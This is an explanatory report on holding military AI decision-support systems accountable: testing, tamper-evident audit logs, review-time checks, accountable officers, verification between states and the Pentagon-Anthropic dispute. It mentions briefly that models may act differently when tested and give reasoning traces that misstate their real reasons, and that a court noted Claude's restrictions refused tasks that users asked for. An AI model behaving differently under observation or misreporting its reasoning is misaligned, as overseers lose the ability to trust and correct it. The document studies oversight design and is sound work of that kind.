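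Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to stress-test decision-support systems in realistic simulated "military ranges". These ranges could test the staff and the software together and measure the errors that neither catches.

A test result applies only to the version, targets and enemy tactics tested. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. In July 2026, US Justice Department lawyers told a court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). They were defending the exclusion of Anthropic as a supplier, but their argument applies equally to the suppliers the Pentagon kept. It is a reason to approve a system only for the tasks it passed, and only until its next major update.

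### What an audit trail must contain

An audit trail is a protected record of the data, outputs and human actions behind a decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers of AI agents to record inputs, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected. An investigator looking into an air strike would also need:

- the exact version of the model, with its settings and thresholds;
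- every database entry it used, with the date on which someone last checked the entry;
- what each screen showed, in what order, including any warnings;
- what each person opened, changed, dismissed or approved, and when;
- the order that went to the unit, and what analysts later found at the site.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that an audit needs different records from the logs engineers usually keep to fix faults, because the reader may be an outsider who arrives long afterwards and can see only part of the system. A military prosecutor is that kind of reader. An investigator should test a model's reasoning traces as one would test a witness's account, since the model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones.

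#### Protecting the record

The usual protection against tampering with a log is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one character changes the fingerprint. Each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on.

*PerceptFence* (2026) describes a prototype log for assistants that watch a user's screen. Its check detects altered or reordered entries, but it accepts a log that has been cut short, or even an empty one. If a military system used the same check, an officer could delete the last ten minutes of the log after a bad strike and the log would still pass. Sending the log's newest fingerprint to an outside office every minute or so would expose the deletion, because the shortened log would no longer match. The software should also not pass on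 a fire order until it has stored the record of who approved it.

A complete log is itself a security risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that such logs become high-value targets for attackers because they may hold the whole task and all the data an AI agent retrieved. A targeting log could give away informants, and it would show an enemy which disguises had worked. Encryption and strict access limits help, but they also give a ministry more ways to keep investigators out.

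#### Replaying one strike

With a good record, investigators could reconstruct a strike in five steps:

1. They compare the log with the fingerprints that the outside office holds.
2. They restore the model, its settings and the database as they stood at the time.
3. They enter the same data. A simple program should give the same output. A language model may not, so they run it many times and see how often the recorded recommendation comes back.
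4. They change one fact at a time, for instance by replacing an old image with a new one, and see whether the recommendation changes.
5. They rebuild what each person saw, minute by minute, and question that person about it.

A replay of the Minab strike could show whether the entry for the school carried an alert and, if so, who dismissed it. It could also settle how much Maven contributed to the mistake, about which press reports differ.

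The second step fails if the exact model no longer exists. AI companies retire commercial models quickly, so the army's contract has to require the supplier to keep every version that went into service. A replay also leaves out whatever people said by phone or in person.

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, compares audit trails to aircraft black boxes, but adds that the record is only an input to an audit and that the audit needs its own authority and independence. Military inquiries are often weak on independence because the investigators usually belong to the same armed forces as the people they question, whereas air accident investigators do not work for the airline.

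### Catching approval without review

An audit trail can reveal whether people reviewed a recommendation or only approved it. In the dispute over Lavender, outsiders have no such record.

Comparing the number of approvals with the hours worked is a check that is hard to cheat. If two analysts approved 240 nominations between them in eight-hour shifts, they had at most four minutes for each one, so they cannot have carried out a ten-minute check on all of them. The commander who set the day's quota could have worked out in advance that it left too little time for the checks.

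Individual review times need more careful interpretation. A quick approval may follow an hour's discussion in another room, and an analyst who knows about the timer can leave a file open without reading it. A more informative check is whether analysts spend longer on doubtful cases than on easy ones, because an analyst who spends the same 18 seconds on every file is probably not reading them. Other informative checks are whether analysts open the latest image and how often they reject anything.

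An army could test its review process by slipping false nominations into an analyst's queue, much as airport security machines insert false pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The results would also give a rough estimate of how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors in a month, or 80%, and also catch 40 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, those 40 are about 80% of the total, so there were about 50 real errors and reviewers missed about ten. With only 20 planted errors, the true number missed could be anywhere from two to about 30.

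Planting errors has a useful side effect, because it gives analysts something to find when real errors are rare.

A planted target must never reach a weapon, so the link to the weapons has to reject it automatically, and the analyst should learn of the mistake at once. During a war it may be safer to plant errors only in a separate queue of old cases, although analysts may then recognise the test and take more care than usual. Commanders will be tempted to suspend the tests when everyone is busy, which is when reviews are most likely to be hasty. Exercises can also test for omissions, for example by removing a clinic from the map to see whether anyone notices.

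### A named accountable officer

Somebody must receive these results and have the power to act on them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australia's defence department requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for every function that uses AI. Officers may delegate authority down the chain of command, but they must document each delegation and each transfer of accountability. Rosen and Anderson-Samways instead propose one named person for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force.

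An army needs to record the names of both the officer who approves a strike and the officer who sets the confidence threshold, because the first usually has no say over the threshold. If only the approving officer is named in the file, he or she will be blamed for both decisions.

Naming an accountable officer for a targeting program achieves little unless that officer has authority over it. On taking the post, the officer should sign an acknowledgment of the program's known faults. The officer should also see the timing data and test results, and be able to suspend the program without permission from the general seeking more targets. The signature matters because officers change posts every few years, and a database error can remain uncorrected through several of these changes.

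Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose adding the requirement for a named person to Directive 3000.09, which does not yet cover decision support. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days. As of November, Blycha and colleagues had found no public evidence that the Pentagon had done so.

### Writing the limits into the software

Audit trails and named officers mostly help after something has gone wrong. Blycha and colleagues want software to stop a forbidden act beforehand, and call their design the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It would work roughly like this:

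1. An organisation enters each AI system in an independent register, which links the system to the person or body legally responsible for it.
2. Planners and lawyers write each order in ordinary language and also as rules that a computer can apply.
3. Before the AI system acts, a separate program compares the act with the rules. It allows the act, refuses it or refers it to a named officer.
4. The program records the result.

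In a fictional military example, an onboard chip blocks a mountain rescue drone from any manoeuvre outside the approved plan, even when the drone has lost its radio link. The drone's authority also expires at limits that the planners set before launch.

The design is for autonomous systems, but parts of it would suit systems that give targeting advice. The separate program could hold back a target nomination until several officers had each consented to it. It could also detect that an update had changed the model since its legal review, and suspend the model until lawyers had reviewed it again.

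The program can also reject data whose source or integrity it cannot verify, but this check shows only that nobody has tampered with a record. The entry for the school in Minab was apparently a genuine record that had gone out of date, so it would probably have passed. A rule that rejects entries older than a year would have caught it, but only if someone had written that rule beforehand.

The approach seems useful for limits on age, area and type of target, which computers can apply. Computers cannot settle whether expected harm is excessive, and Blycha and colleagues leave that to commanders and lawyers. The researchers also concede that an officer may approve a request without evaluating it, and the system would record that approval but not prevent it. Whoever controls the checking program might forge or suppress its records. Simulations of the design are running on a supercomputer, but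 the researchers have not yet published results, so its benefits are still only predicted.

### Checks between states

A government that accepts all these checks at home may still refuse to show the results to a rival. The table compares four checks that states could agree on.

| Check | What it could reveal | Secrets at risk | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Stated policy and types of system | Few | Vague wording, or lying |
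| Inspections | Software and procedures on the day | Targets, sources and weaknesses | Changing the software afterwards |
| Commitments to logs | Whether a record changed later | None until a state opens an entry | False or missing entries |
| Limits on computing power | Large data centres and chip purchases | Military and commercial workloads | Small or civilian computers |

The most direct treatment of the problem is *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a June 2026 proposal by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. For example, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument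 can measure a model's future behaviour in this way, and research into how neural networks work internally has not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree on which parts of a military system they could share for inspection without revealing too much. These could include parts such as its code, training data, logs or weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Fujimoto and Benz also cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a warning, since it still has no formal verification system. Biological research is spread across governments and companies, and most of it also has peaceful uses. The same is true of AI, and software is easier to hide than a laboratory.

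Their pessimism is justified for an agreement about what models will do in a crisis. A more modest agreement might cover what staff do, such as obtaining a second source for every target, which would leave records that someone could check.

#### Declarations and inspections

A state could declare which tasks it uses AI for and how it tests the software. Such a declaration takes little effort, and even a false one gives a whistleblower a definite claim to contradict. But a phrase like "under human control" could describe almost any procedure, so a useful declaration would have to contain specific facts, such as the minimum number of people who review each target.

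No government at war would let inspectors watch the screens in a targeting headquarters, which show who the next targets are and how the army found them. A demonstration on invented data would protect those secrets, but the staff would take more care than usual, so inspectors would learn too little about their normal practice.

Nuclear warning is more promising because it involves few sites and both sides fear the same accident. At the end of 1999, Russian and American officers watched missile-warning data together at an air base in Colorado because people worried that computers would misread the date. A similar arrangement could let each side see how the other handles an alarm, and could stop a false alarm from going unchallenged. It would not reveal what software a rival runs at its own sites.

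#### Committing to a log without showing it

Cryptography offers a way to postpone disclosure. An army could commit itself to a day's records as follows:

1. At midnight, a computer takes the fingerprints of all the day's log entries and combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint remains. Each entry includes some random characters, so that nobody can guess its contents and test the guess.
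2. The army gives that one fingerprint to a rival or an international body, which learns nothing about the entries from it.
3. If a dispute arises years later, the army discloses the entry for one strike and the few fingerprints that connect it to the day's total. For a day with a million entries, 20 are enough.
4. The other side repeats the calculation. If the result matches, the entry has not changed since that midnight.

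The technique is well established. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) cites a public standard that uses it to help browsers detect false security certificates for websites.

A match does not mean that the entry was true when the army wrote it, or that the army logged everything. A unit could run a second copy of the program and record nothing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this problem by committing a data centre to a record of all its traffic with the outside world, so that hidden requests would leave a trace. The method does not cover computers that a state never declared, and a laptop in a command tent may send nothing through a data centre. The army can also refuse to open the entry, which would look bad, but governments have endured worse embarrassment over secret operations.

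#### Limits on computing power

Most research on verifying AI agreements deals with the chips that companies use to train the largest models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty under which inspectors would monitor declared data centres continuously and rerun some of their work to check the declarations. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The draft cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already supplements its visits with round-the-clock surveillance.

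Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined where such checks would fail first. They think inspectors could control declared sites and track new chips, because very few companies can make them. Finding hidden computers is much harder. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI could place only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips in particular buildings, although it traced 15.7 million to an owner.

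Limits on computing power are close to unworkable for decision support. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, but a finished program that ranks vehicles may run on a few machines in a basement. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting computing power only for military AI, where they suspect it tracks risk more closely than elsewhere. They present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. Even if they are right, an army could rent civilian computers or adapt a civilian model, and the limit would not affect whether anyone checks the program's output.

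Publishing verification methods also carries a risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that work of this kind could guide evaders.

### Withholding approval and money

Detecting a violation changes little unless someone can impose a consequence. This is easiest before a system enters service, when an official can refuse to certify it or a legislature can withhold funding. The official should not report to the manager of the programme under review.

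Withdrawing a system is slow once staff depend on it. In March 2026 the Pentagon determined that Anthropic's models were a national security risk and ordered its offices to remove them "as soon as practical", but allowed up to 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An army that found a dangerous fault during a war would face a similar delay unless it had a second supplier or had kept its staff in practice without the software.

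Contracts can impose duties that the law does not yet impose. A buyer can require the supplier to preserve old versions, record who dismisses a warning, and accept payment only after the system passes its tests. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon buy only systems that meet common reliability standards, which might include faithful and readable reasoning traces. No supplier of language models can yet guarantee faithful traces, so strictly requiring them would effectively ban the Pentagon from buying language models.

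A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would use the Pentagon's purchasing power to make AI suppliers report problems. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would cover companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and serious flaws or worrying model behaviour within seven days. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate. The Pentagon would learn much more about its suppliers, but these reports would usually miss how the military uses a program, because the supplier of a targeting program, for example, usually cannot know that an analyst spends 20 seconds on each name.

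### Discipline, inspectors and legislatures

Analysts can be punished under military discipline for neglecting a duty, provided the duty is specific enough. If an analyst is ordered to open an image less than 30 days old before approving a building as a target, a prosecutor can use the audit trail to confirm a failure to do so. A failure to "exercise appropriate care" is much harder to prove.

Armies should punish people for skipping the check, not for honest mistakes, because people who fear punishment for mistakes hide them. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and regulators learn of dangers they would otherwise miss. Superiors should also be subject to discipline. If the timing data show that nobody could have met the day's quota with proper checks, the person who set the quota is more to blame than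 the analysts.

Commanders may not want to discover their own failures to comply, so outside scrutiny is needed. The Pentagon's inspector general has wide access to its records. However, as long as Congress receives notice, the law lets the secretary of defense halt an inquiry to protect operational plans or intelligence, both of which targeting records contain.

Legislatures control budgets and can summon ministers, but they depend heavily on what ministries tell them. In 2015 a Dutch air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government publicly confirmed its role only in 2019, after journalists had identified it. The Pentagon has similarly withheld its findings on Minab. A law could set a deadline for such findings and give a committee with security clearance direct access to the audit trail, so members need not rely on the ministry's summary.

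### Suppliers' terms and the Anthropic dispute

Suppliers can also restrict how an army uses their products. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best test of this. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

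Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the wording, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. That label also bars contractors from using the models in their work for the Pentagon.

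Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views, but her order still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the full court would probably agree to one.

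The episode gives little reason to expect that a supplier can enforce limits on advice. Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions covered decision support, and Claude reportedly ran inside Maven during the dispute. A supplier can also see little of what happens on a classified network. It can train a model to refuse certain tasks, which works without monitoring, but a commander has good reason to fear a refusal in the middle of an operation.

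Competition weakens a supplier's position further. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. By May, as Vincent reports, eight companies had agreed to provide AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The appeals ruling may also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. If so, outsiders would hear less about how the military uses these products.

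The majority wrote that the president and the secretary, not a company, must decide how to balance the risks. The democratic case for this is strong, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives and another company's terms might be reckless. But the law has few rules about machine advice, so a term permitting "any lawful use" restricts little of it. Congress could bind every supplier and user to the same limit by statute, which no single company's contract can do.

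### Export controls and reciprocity

A state can put pressure on another country's army by refusing to sell it chips, software or sensors, or by attaching conditions to the sale. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. A refusal can therefore set an army back, but it also slows the country's hospitals and universities, and it affects an army that reviews its targets carefully as much as one that doesn't. Exporters cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download. They also cannot use export controls against themselves, and some of the heaviest users of targeting software are exporters.

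Reciprocity means that each state keeps to a limit for as long as the other does. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States withheld some of its own data in response, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A state can respond this way only to a breach it can detect. If it merely suspects that a rival's officers approve whatever the software recommends, it has to choose between ignoring the suspicion and abandoning the limit without proof. Additional Protocol I also forbids reprisals against civilians, so a state bound by it may not retaliate for careless targeting by doing the same.

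Allies have better leverage because they work in joint headquarters, where they can see how a partner reviews its targets, and they can refuse to share intelligence or bases with a partner that does it badly. Coalition members already place national restrictions, known as caveats, on what their forces may do. Blycha and colleagues propose writing these caveats into both partners' software, so that one country's system would reject a request that broke the other's rules. Even without new software, a government could share its satellite images on the condition that the partner has a second source for every target, and stop sending them if its liaison officers reported that nobody was checking.
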